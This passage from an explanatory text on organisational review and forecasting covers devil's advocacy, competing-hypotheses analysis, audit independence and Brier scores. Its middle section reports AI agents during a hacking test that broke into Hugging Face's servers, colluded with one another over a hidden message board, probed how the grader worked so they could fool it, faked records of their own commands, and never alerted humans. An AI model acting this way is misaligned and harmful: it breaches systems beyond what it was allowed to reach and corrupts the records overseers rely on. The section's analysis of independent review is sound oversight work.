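5. The director decides, and records which objections changed the plan and why the others didn't.

The role should rotate, because colleagues soon learn to discount someone who always objects.

Laboratory evidence generally favours devil's advocacy over no criticism. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis compared people who received only an expert's recommendation with people who also received a devil's advocate's criticism of it. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that those who received the criticism made better judgements. Many of the tasks had a known answer, so this is evidence about accuracy, but a laboratory prediction is much simpler than a decision to replace a hospital's software.

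*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) used a more realistic task, in which groups of middle managers worked on strategic planning. Groups with a devil's advocate made higher-quality decisions than groups that aimed for consensus. Nobody carried out the strategies, so quality here means how good the decision looked on paper.

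Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that someone playing a role could replace someone who really disagreed. In an experiment that she and her colleagues published in 2001, groups faced either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. Some groups knew that the advocate agreed with the position being argued, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know the advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent prompted more and better original thinking than any version of the role. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of further arguments for their original view, which may explain the difference. These experiments measured what people thought of, so they don't show that sincere dissent leads to more accurate decisions.

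Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied how groups search for information, using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone began with the same preference, and in others one person disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the assigned role to stop groups from looking mainly for evidence that supported their preferred option. The researchers measured the search rather than the quality of the decisions, though a more balanced search ought to improve them.

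Schwenk's result and Nemeth's are compatible, because Schwenk mostly compared devil's advocates with no critic and Nemeth compared them with sincere dissenters. A manager should therefore ask people to write down their preferences before the discussion, and invite anyone who disagrees to make the case. If nobody does, a devil's advocate is a sensible substitute. Sincere dissenters risk their careers more than someone playing a role does, so they need the protection that a formal channel for disagreement is supposed to give.

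### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Premortems and devil's advocates challenge one favoured plan. *Analysis of competing hypotheses* starts with several possible explanations and tries to eliminate them. Richards Heuer, an analyst at the CIA, developed it to counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it too much weight. In outline, the analyst:

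1. lists all the plausible explanations, preferably with help from people who disagree;
2. lists the evidence, including anything expected that is missing;
3. marks whether each item fits each explanation;
4. sets aside items that fit every explanation equally well;
5. prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it;
6. asks which one or two items the conclusion depends on, and rechecks them;
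7. reports the surviving alternatives and what would change the conclusion.

Suppose the hospital whose error reports rose from 40 to 60 a month had also introduced a new form with a wider definition of an error.

| Evidence | More errors | More reporting | Wider definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports rose by half | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| An outside review of patient records found no more harm than before | Doesn't fit | Fits | Fits |
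| The rise began two months before the new form | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |

The rise doesn't help to choose between the explanations. The other two items favour the explanation that reporting increased. That conclusion depends heavily on the outside review, so the analyst should check how many records the reviewers read.

The table encourages people to consider alternatives, but it discards information about how strong each piece of evidence is. An item that is slightly surprising under one explanation can get the same mark as one that almost rules it out. Two reports that repeat the same rumour can also count as two items against an explanation. A probability calculation would weight each item by how much more likely it is under one explanation than another, and would count the rumour once.

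Tests with intelligence analysts have been disappointing. In a 2008 experiment, Paul Lehner and colleagues asked people to assess evidence about the cause of an explosion on a US Navy ship. The method reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no professional experience of intelligence analysis.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami measured accuracy directly in 2018. In a group of 50 analysts, they compared those who had just learned the method with those who were free to work as they liked. The analysts estimated probabilities that the researchers could calculate exactly. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's estimates were slightly more accurate.

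Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel examined the analysts' written work in 2019. They found mixed evidence on confirmation bias and signs that the method might make judgements less consistent. The trained analysts had also skipped some steps, so defenders of the method can blame the training, though busy analysts at work are likely to skip steps too.

Mandel and his colleagues improved accuracy much more by adjusting each analyst's estimates so that the probabilities of all the possible answers added up to 100 percent, then combining the estimates of several analysts. Together, these steps reduced the average error by 61 percent. An organisation can still use the table to set out the evidence, then have several people estimate the probabilities separately before they compare answers.

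## Independent review

A red team usually works at the request of the people responsible for the plan or system it attacks. An independent review can also examine how those people made their decisions, which gives them a reason to influence what the reviewers see and write. Organisations tend to call any outside review independent, so an auditor has to check how the review was actually arranged.

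### Checking whether a review is independent

Six questions cover most of what matters, and documents will answer nearly all of them:

1. Who chose the reviewers, and who pays them? The contract shows this, but it is also worth asking whether the reviewers hope for more work.
2. Who set the scope? An auditor can compare the questions the reviewers wanted to ask with the ones in the final agreement.
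3. What data did the reviewers see? Somebody has to select it, and the reviewers need a way to check that nothing important is missing.
4. How long did they have, and how many people?
5. Who could edit the report or stop its publication?
6. Who has to respond to the findings, and by when?

A review that is independent in most respects can still be unreliable if it lacks independence in one. For example, reviewers who are free to publish whatever they like will honestly write a favourable report if they see only favourable documents.

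Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) provide good experimental evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. They ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. About half the factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The others were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund, and a separate team repeated some of the measurements. Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Those under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the change in payment or the repeat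 measurements.

Reviewers can rarely be completely separate from the organisation they review. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, needs a manufacturer's engineers to explain how their aircraft works, so it makes the company a "party" to the investigation. The company's staff help to collect facts and can propose conclusions, but the NTSB's own staff do the analysis and its board members vote on the cause. The company keeps some influence because it supplies much of the expertise, but it cannot rewrite the report.

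### The three lines model

Large organisations also try to build some independence into their own structure. The best-known scheme is the *three lines model* from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body.

| Line | Role | In an operating theatre | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating staff | Do the work and control its everyday risks | The surgical team counts the sponges | Researchers run a hacking test in an isolated environment |
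| Risk oversight | Sets rules, advises the operating staff and challenges them | The safety office writes the counting policy and follows up incidents | Security and safety staff set the isolation rules and can stop a test |
| Internal audit | Checks whether the other two lines work, and tells the board | Auditors watch some counts and compare them with the records | Auditors check whether past alerts led to a decision |

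Internal auditors are still employees, but answering to the board protects them. The board should approve their budget and have the final say on hiring or dismissing the head of audit. This helps when the problem lies with management, but much less when the board itself would prefer not to know about a problem.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argues that developers of the most advanced AI models need an internal audit team. Without one, a board learns about the company's risks mainly from the executives who manage them. Schuett expects auditors to find safety practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture, and give whistleblowers someone to approach. The proposal borrows from banking and other industries, where the evidence that internal audit reduces harm is limited. Joseph Carcello and colleagues (2020) found that managers of audited units in one multinational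 company reported a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But the study measured managers' perceptions, and passing an audit may make a manager feel safer even if the risk hasn't fallen.

OpenAI has parts of this structure. According to OpenAI's technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, two bodies reviewed the company's investigation and repairs. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of safety leaders from across the company and makes recommendations to its executives, so it is part of risk oversight. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation and is the kind of body internal auditors would report to. The report mentions no audit team that gathers evidence for the committee. If there isn't one, the committee has to rely on what managers tell it or bring in outsiders.

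### Whether reviews change anything

Public review bodies keep unusually good records of what happens to their recommendations. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checks after four years how many of its recommendations agencies have carried out. In most recent years the share has been about three quarters, against a target of 80 percent. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that recipients have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations over its history.

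These rates are impressive because neither the GAO nor the NTSB can order an agency to act. However, an agency has to tell Congress within 180 days what it is doing about a GAO recommendation, and the Department of Transportation has to answer the NTSB in writing within 90 days. Both bodies also decide for themselves whether a recommendation is closed.

An implementation rate is still a weak measure of a review's effect. Like a completion rate for corrective actions, it gives easy changes the same weight as hard ones, so an organisation can implement 80 percent of recommendations while rejecting the few that would have removed the main hazard. Reviewers can also raise their rate by recommending smaller changes or changes the organisation already plans to make.

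The rate also shows little about delay, because a recommendation completed after 50 years counts the same as one completed after six months. In 1970, after two trains collided in Connecticut, the NTSB recommended an automatic system that would stop a train if its driver missed a signal. Congress made such systems compulsory on many lines in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them at the end of 2020. The NTSB has counted more than 300 deaths in accidents since 1969 that the technology could have prevented.

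An organisation can also carry out a recommendation without achieving what the reviewers wanted. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office independent of its programmes, and NASA did so. After Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, investigators found that NASA's safety staff still depended for their resources on the shuttle programme they were supposed to challenge.

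The Columbia investigators therefore defined independence in more detail, recommending a technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's engineering requirements and decide on every exception to them. It should have no responsibility for cost or schedule, and NASA headquarters should fund it directly. NASA set up a version of this authority before shuttle flights resumed in 2005 and later reorganised it.

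The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next launch because foam might break off the fuel tank, as it had on Columbia. NASA's administrator overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight went well, though that doesn't prove he was right. But the objection had reached the person making the decision, and he had to answer it. During Columbia's last flight, by contrast, engineers asked for images of the damaged wing and never got them.

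It is hard to say whether the authority made the shuttle safer. NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. It had lost two shuttles in the 113 flights before that, and at the same rate it would have had about a 68 percent chance of 22 safe flights anyway. Any improvement could also have come from the redesigned fuel tank or the new inspections of each shuttle in orbit.

Brazil's federal government chose towns by lottery to audit for misuse of public money, and some were chosen more than once. Because selection was random, Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2018) could estimate the effect of an earlier audit more clearly by comparing towns that had already had one with towns facing their first. An earlier audit reduced corruption by about 8 percent. The researchers attribute most of this to officials' fear of prosecution, so the same audits might have achieved less if nobody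 had acted on the findings.

### Two reports on the Hugging Face break-in

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI and an outside team published separate reports on how AI agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. The outside team came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

OpenAI's technical report mainly describes the intrusion and its origins. It traces the agents' first improvised messages to each other back to the spring, and follows the attack step by step. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Separately, they also attacked OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

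OpenAI could examine how the main model had learned to behave this way, which the outsiders could not. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it read the original, copied the software and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that the model probed its surroundings for unauthorised routes more often as one of its training runs went on. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common.

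Some of the most reassuring claims in OpenAI's report are about what would have happened under different conditions. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that the instructions and software used in its public products can reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. These claims may well be right, but METR, the outside team, did not check them. It had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its contents was outside the agreed scope.

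### What the outsiders added

The two accounts differ most on motive. The agents were taking a hacking test in which they had to prove they had broken into a program by retrieving a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI's technical report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags days before the attack, within hours of setting up their message board.

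The agents had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check their logs and fail any agent that had obtained the flag by cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The evidence on motive is good but not clear-cut. METR's team had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scoring system, but 89 also hoped to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Asked to pick one main motive for each agent, the model chose the scoring system for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The team did not have time to check the labels carefully.

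OpenAI's shorter summary, published the same day, is closer to METR's account. It still describes looking up solutions as a primary driver, but adds that most agents already had the correct flag and that many kept going because they were worried about the grader. This difference affects the choice of fix, because hiding the answers better would have done little to stop agents that already had them.

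The outsiders also described in much more detail how the agents worked together. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Some agents persuaded others that were low on computing budget to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results but might help the group. A few began signing their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally impersonated another.

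Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The team searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human, and found between three and six. None of these agents alerted a human. Some of the agents reasoned that they had no way to report what they had seen, which is useful to know when designing a reporting channel for AI systems.

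The OpenAI and METR reports are hard to reconcile on whether agents managed to falsify records of their actions. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had successfully faked some of the recorded commands or results, mostly in small tests. The two may be describing different logs. If they are describing the same logs, one of the statements is wrong, and it matters which, because OpenAI's monitoring depends on those records.

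### What neither report covered

Neither report explains why earlier warnings inside OpenAI did not lead anyone to stop the tests in time. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its own processes, and the outside reviewers had agreed not to examine them. This is the largest gap for a reader who wants to know whether the company can correct its errors.

No one tested whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's team could not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether the planned fixes would work. OpenAI discusses all three, and says it engaged outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. But it retained them to assist its lawyers, so their check was less independent than METR's.

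Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also omits the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents. The outside team's list of questions covered the instructions, but its answer described them only in general terms. Forlini adds that Hugging Face's own post-mortem, published in July, includes lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report is almost all text.

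### The checklist applied

METR described the terms of its review in detail, which makes it possible to answer the six questions.

| Question | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid? | OpenAI invited the team. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models | Weak on choice, fairly strong on pay |
| Who set the scope? | OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request | Weak |
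| What data? | About 1,300 unredacted transcripts, most of them with small gaps, and the main message board, but no use of the model behind most of the attack | Weak at first, much better by the end |
| How long? | Three people, six days on site | Weak |
| Who could edit? | OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, but the team could say whether a removal mattered | Mixed |
| Who must respond? | METR describes no duty on OpenAI to respond, and repairs were outside the scope | Missing |

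The dates excluded the weeks in which agents first learned to communicate and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later, which narrowed the window further. The team also could not run new experiments on the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

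The data improved only because the team kept measuring what was missing. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts, then roughly 200 more. On a second visit, the team picked random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. The team could trace only a few of the messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated this check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

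OpenAI then invited the team back for a third visit and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team had already seen. This time the team could identify the probable author of 99 out of 100 random messages. It also learned from the fuller data that agents had succeeded in faking parts of their records, which it would have missed had it published after the second visit. Any reviewer with two records of the same events, such as a hospital's pharmacy log and its patients' notes, can use the same check.

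Three people could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also supplied about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that a careful person would probably have avoided. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Its summaries also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they described. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

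The team found no case of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have caught one. It would have helped to have a model from another company reread a sample, so that people could check the cases where the two models disagreed. Some lies could still have been missed, since two models can share the same blind spots.

OpenAI had the power to edit the public report, and it allowed 30 of the more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning that the team had quoted in the private version. Others are paraphrased. METR states at the top of its report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it. Readers have to trust METR on this, but the statement is valuable because METR could have withheld it if it and OpenAI had disagreed.

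### Voluntary review and its limits

Speed is the best argument for the voluntary arrangement. OpenAI and METR agreed terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in. The team started work that evening and published four weeks later. NTSB investigations commonly take a year or more, and by then an AI company may have replaced both the model and the system that failed to contain it. The team also saw the agents' unedited reasoning and spoke to nine researchers at some length. A company might resist giving that access if it thought a regulator was building a case.

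The right to publish limitations also seems to have given the team some leverage. The team asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI chose to continue with what it had already supplied, saying that fuller data would take much longer to assemble. The company offered a much more complete set only after the team warned in a second draft that important events might be missing. One case can't establish that the warning caused the change, but a company that hopes to benefit from an independent report has an obvious reason to want such a warning removed.

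The main objection is that the company chose the reviewers and set the limits of what they could examine. METR's own report provides the best evidence for this. The team wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. The team stands by its conclusions. This pressure can exist without any threat from OpenAI, and it can affect unpaid reviewers too, because they still depend on being invited.

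Voluntary review also produces a misleading sample. Companies with the most to hide are the least likely to invite reviewers, so published reviews make the industry look more open than it is. This supports GovAI's proposal for compulsory investigation of serious cases, but it is not a good reason to dismiss the METR report, which corrected the accepted account of motive and disclosed its own weaknesses in unusual detail.

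A company could make its next voluntary review more independent without waiting for a law. It could agree terms with the reviewers before an incident, when neither knows what the review will find. The board's safety committee could choose the reviewers, or draw them by lot from a list, as in Gujarat. The reviewers could publish every question the company refused to let them ask. A third party could settle disputes over redactions, and the company could promise a written response within 90 days.

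More time would also help. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing the basic facts first. Under that plan, the August report would be the first stage, and OpenAI would still need to give outsiders access for the second.

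## Scoring an organisation's forecasts

Independent reviewers usually arrive after something has gone wrong, when it is hard to establish what people expected beforehand. A recorded forecast avoids this problem. If managers wrote in January that a project had a 90 percent chance of finishing by June, nobody has to reconstruct in July what they believed. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* argues that experts who assess themselves only through critical reviews often draw lessons that are measurably wrong. A single forecast proves little, since things with a 10 percent chance do happen, but a few dozen can reveal a consistent error.

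### Choosing and writing the questions

A forecast is worth collecting only if it could change what someone does. Suppose a hospital is replacing its drug-ordering software and must decide whether to keep the old system for another year. Keeping it costs £50,000. If the hospital gives it up and the new software is late, emergency arrangements will cost £500,000. Keeping the old system is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of a delay is above 10 percent (50,000 divided by 500,000). A rise in the forecast from 5 to 15 percent should change the decision, but a rise from 30 to 40 percent should not.

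"Will the new software be ready by summer?" is a poor question for a hospital to forecast, because people can disagree afterwards about what "ready" meant. A better question is whether staff on each of the 30 wards will have placed a real drug order through it by midnight on 30 June, according to the software's log. The hospital should also name someone to settle disputes and decide in advance what happens if a ward closes.

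Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, give an example from intelligence work. They start with an invented passage, typical of real reports, which says that a country "will be more at risk of widespread internal violence". They turn this into the question of whether two named groups will have a lethal confrontation before 1 January 2014. They define a lethal confrontation as at least 100 deaths within a week, with at least ten on each side, and list the news sources that will be used to decide whether one occurred.

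A precise question can miss what matters, because the country could suffer a great deal of violence without meeting that definition. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a 2021 report by Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland for the lending company Upstart, describes the same difficulty with the question of who will "control" the US Senate. Defining control as more than half the seats ignores the vice president's casting vote and independents who side with a party. Two or three precise questions about different signs of the same thing will often inform a decision better than one.

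Each forecaster should record a number, the date and a short reason before discussing the question with anyone. If they change their minds later, the organisation should keep the old number as well. Words are a poor substitute for a number because readers can misinterpret them. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of success". They had put the chance at about 30 percent, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouragement.

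Once outcomes are known, forecasters need to see how often they were right at each level of confidence. A bad miss may be a reason to review the assumption behind it. Using the scores in appraisals is usually a mistake, since people can improve their scores by forecasting only easy questions.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A lower score is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

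Suppose a manager gives each of 20 projects a 90 percent chance of finishing on time, and 14 do. Each of those 14 adds 0.1 squared, or 0.01, to the total, and each of the six late ones adds 0.9 squared, or 0.81. The total is 5.0, and dividing by 20 gives a score of 0.25. Someone who gave every project a 50 percent chance would have got the same score.

If the manager had said 70 percent each time, the score would have been 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the *calibration error*, the squared gap between the stated 90 percent and the actual 70 percent. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because if each project had an independent 90 percent chance of finishing on time, 14 or fewer would do so only about 1 percent of the time. But if one supplier delayed all six late projects, the evidence of overconfidence is much weaker.

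The score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

*Uncertainty* depends only on the questions. It is the share of events that happened multiplied by the share that didn't, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. *Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. With the forecasts grouped by stated probability, it is the squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate, averaged over all the forecasts. The calibration error is the same kind of average, but of the squared gap between each group's stated probability and its success rate.

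Three forecasters could give quite different answers about the same 20 projects:

| Forecasts | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 70% for all 20 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for ten, of which 9 finish on time, and 50% for ten, of which 5 do | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.17 |

The forecaster who says 70 percent for every project is perfectly calibrated but no use to a director who can rescue only a few. The last forecaster is equally well calibrated and also identifies the ten projects that need attention.

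Uncertainty depends on the questions, so comparing the scores of two teams that forecast different things is unfair. It is better to compare a team's score with that of a simple rule applied to the same questions. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* did this for researchers forecasting their own trials. On average, the researchers gave a 72 percent chance of finishing on schedule, but only 13 percent of the trials did. Their Brier score on this question was 0.52, while a rule based on how often such trials finish on time scored 0.14. An organisation with records of past projects should therefore start from the usual rate of delay and ask the project's leader for reasons to depart from it.

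### How well calibrated are professionals?

The Canadian government scored its own intelligence forecasts, which few intelligence organisations do. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts of the Middle East and Africa had made over about six years. Outside experts decided what had happened. The Brier score was 0.074, which splits as follows:

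0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

These are very good results. Resolution was about three quarters of the uncertainty, and 94 percent of the forecasts were on the right side of 50 percent. The analysts wrote the forecasts themselves, so some of the questions may have been easy. The main score also omits about a fifth of the numerical forecasts, mostly because they were too vague for the experts to judge. When Mandel and Barnes included these with partial marks, the score worsened only to 0.090.

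The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. They could tell likely events from unlikely ones better than their probabilities suggested, especially on hard or important questions. Mandel and Barnes showed that a simple conversion table could correct most of this, for example by changing 75 percent to 90 percent. They derived the table from the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably help less with new ones. It also changed 90 percent to certainty, which would be risky to report to a minister.

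Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found the opposite fault, overconfidence, in a much larger group. He collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they called 90 percent likely were true only 58 percent of the time. Those answers alone would have a Brier score of about 0.35, worse than answering 50 percent every time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

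Friedman's officials answered a survey alone. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own subjects, and their managers reviewed the forecasts and often consulted other experts. Either difference could explain the results, so an organisation can't assume that its staff are overconfident. Training that made the Canadian analysts more cautious would have made their forecasts worse.

### Pooling forecasts

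The simplest way to improve on individual forecasts is to average several of them. Suppose three people put the chance that the hospital's software will be on time at 50, 70 and 90 percent. If it is on time, their scores average 0.117, while the pooled forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09. If it is late, the pooled forecast is better by the same amount. A pooled forecast can never score worse than the average of the individual scores, though it may score worse than the best of them.

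Choosing a forecasting team's members well helps. In a tournament for AI systems in summer 2026, a team of the ten best systems performed about as well as ten professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 did much worse (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

People can also share their reasons without meeting. In the *Delphi method*, they submit estimates and reasons anonymously, read one another's, and then estimate again. This limits the influence of whoever is most senior or talks the most.

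In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents suggests a probability of about 70 percent. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, and people who are more confident can bet more. A market can therefore give more weight to people who know more, but it needs enough traders and takes more of their time.

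It is not clear that markets are more accurate than good individual forecasters. Stastny and Lehner compared an internal market run by US intelligence agencies with the agencies' analysis reports on 99 questions. The reports rarely gave probabilities, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 11 percentage points closer to the outcome than those estimates.

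In *Too soon to tell*, Mandel (2019) reanalysed the data and found that the five readers' own forecasts, made alone before they opened the reports, were about as accurate as the market's (Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188). Their estimates of what the reports implied were less accurate, at 0.252. The market may therefore have beaten the readers' interpretation of the reports rather than the judgement of the people who wrote them.

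### Markets at Google, Ford and Koch

The best evidence on prediction markets inside companies comes from *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), which covers Google, Ford and Koch Industries, an American maker of basic materials. Koch appears as "Firm X" in the published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015).

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 2005–2007 | 2010 | 2008–2013 |
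| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in relevant departments | Hand-picked staff |
| Traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, such as deadlines and user numbers | Weekly car sales, and the appeal of new features | The economy, commodity prices and politics |
| Reward | $10,000 in raffle prizes each quarter | A few $100 gift certificates | Recognition |
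| Squared error compared with in-house experts | 27% lower | About 25% lower, for sales | 8–9% lower |

Ford's result is the most impressive, because its sales forecasters were specialists whose figures the company used to plan production. But it covers only six vehicle lines over 13 weeks, and chance could explain it. At Google and Koch, the "expert forecasts" came from people who helped set up the questions by choosing ranges or thresholds. They may have put less effort into those choices than into a formal forecast.

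Prices were fairly well calibrated at Google and Koch, but not in Ford's market on new features. Prices there implied that features with mixed support among staff had a reasonable chance of appealing to customers, but almost none reached the required level of interest in focus groups. Ford's market was also the youngest, with only 15 days of usable data.

Google's employees were too optimistic, mainly about deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that contracts on finishing a project on time were overpriced by roughly 24 percentage points. They found no clear bias on product quality or user numbers. Members of a project's team and their friends tended to bet on its success, as did new employees. The optimism was also stronger the day after Google's shares rose, which suggests that mood contributed to it as well as any wish to impress management. More experienced traders bet against the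 optimism, and it had largely disappeared by the end of the period.

Google's prediction market also had fewer independent opinions than traders. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that people who sat within a few feet of one another tended to trade alike. An organisation that wants varied opinions should therefore recruit forecasters from different offices and departments.

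### When almost everyone makes the same mistake

Pooling forecasts cannot remove an error that everybody shares. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions about AI with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

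Some of the largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though the result had not yet been formally validated. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

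Todd traced his errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also not fully appreciated that progress was steady on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2 to 4 percent is the same size as a rise from 10 to 20 percent because both double the score. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

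His comparison is informal and gives no Brier scores. Many of the predictions depended on the same trend, so a dozen misses could amount to one mistake. Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. Forecasts for most of the other tests were fairly close too, though the median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

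In Todd's comparison, the company leaders' public statements are the closest thing to forecasts by AI laboratories. They are a poor guide to what the laboratories expect internally, because leaders also speak to attract investors and staff. A laboratory that wants to keep its forecasts private until the outcome is known could publish a hash of each one, as Anthropic does with its reports of software flaws.

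Scored forecasts would be most useful for safety decisions. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, staff could have written down the chance that an agent would reach the internet within a month. An agent did so the next day. One low estimate would not have proved the staff overconfident, but a series of forecasts could show how much to trust their assurances.

### Whether accurate forecasts change decisions

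Most of this research measures accuracy, and there is much less evidence that forecasts change what organisations do. Google had failed to hire a senior executive for an important project for six quarters, and traders in its prediction market had bet heavily against success. An executive joked to the staff about the betting and said management had changed its plans for the team and the kind of candidate it wanted. Google made the hire that quarter. The market may have helped, but six quarters of failure had already given management a strong reason to change its plans.

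Ford announced in 2011 that it had dropped a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in its prediction market. This is better evidence that a market affected a decision, although it comes from a press release and nobody knows how the two products would have sold.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects became a well-known failure. The managers may have had legitimate reasons, such as keeping sensitive information from employees who owned shares. But the companies lost a source of warnings when those warnings were important.

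A forecast can also lose value before it reaches the decision-maker. The Canadian analysts' probabilities appeared only in internal drafts, and the finished reports expressed them in words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, later found that accuracy fell substantially when readers had to interpret such words themselves. Including the numbers in the finished reports would be an easy improvement.

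### Why companies give up, and what has changed

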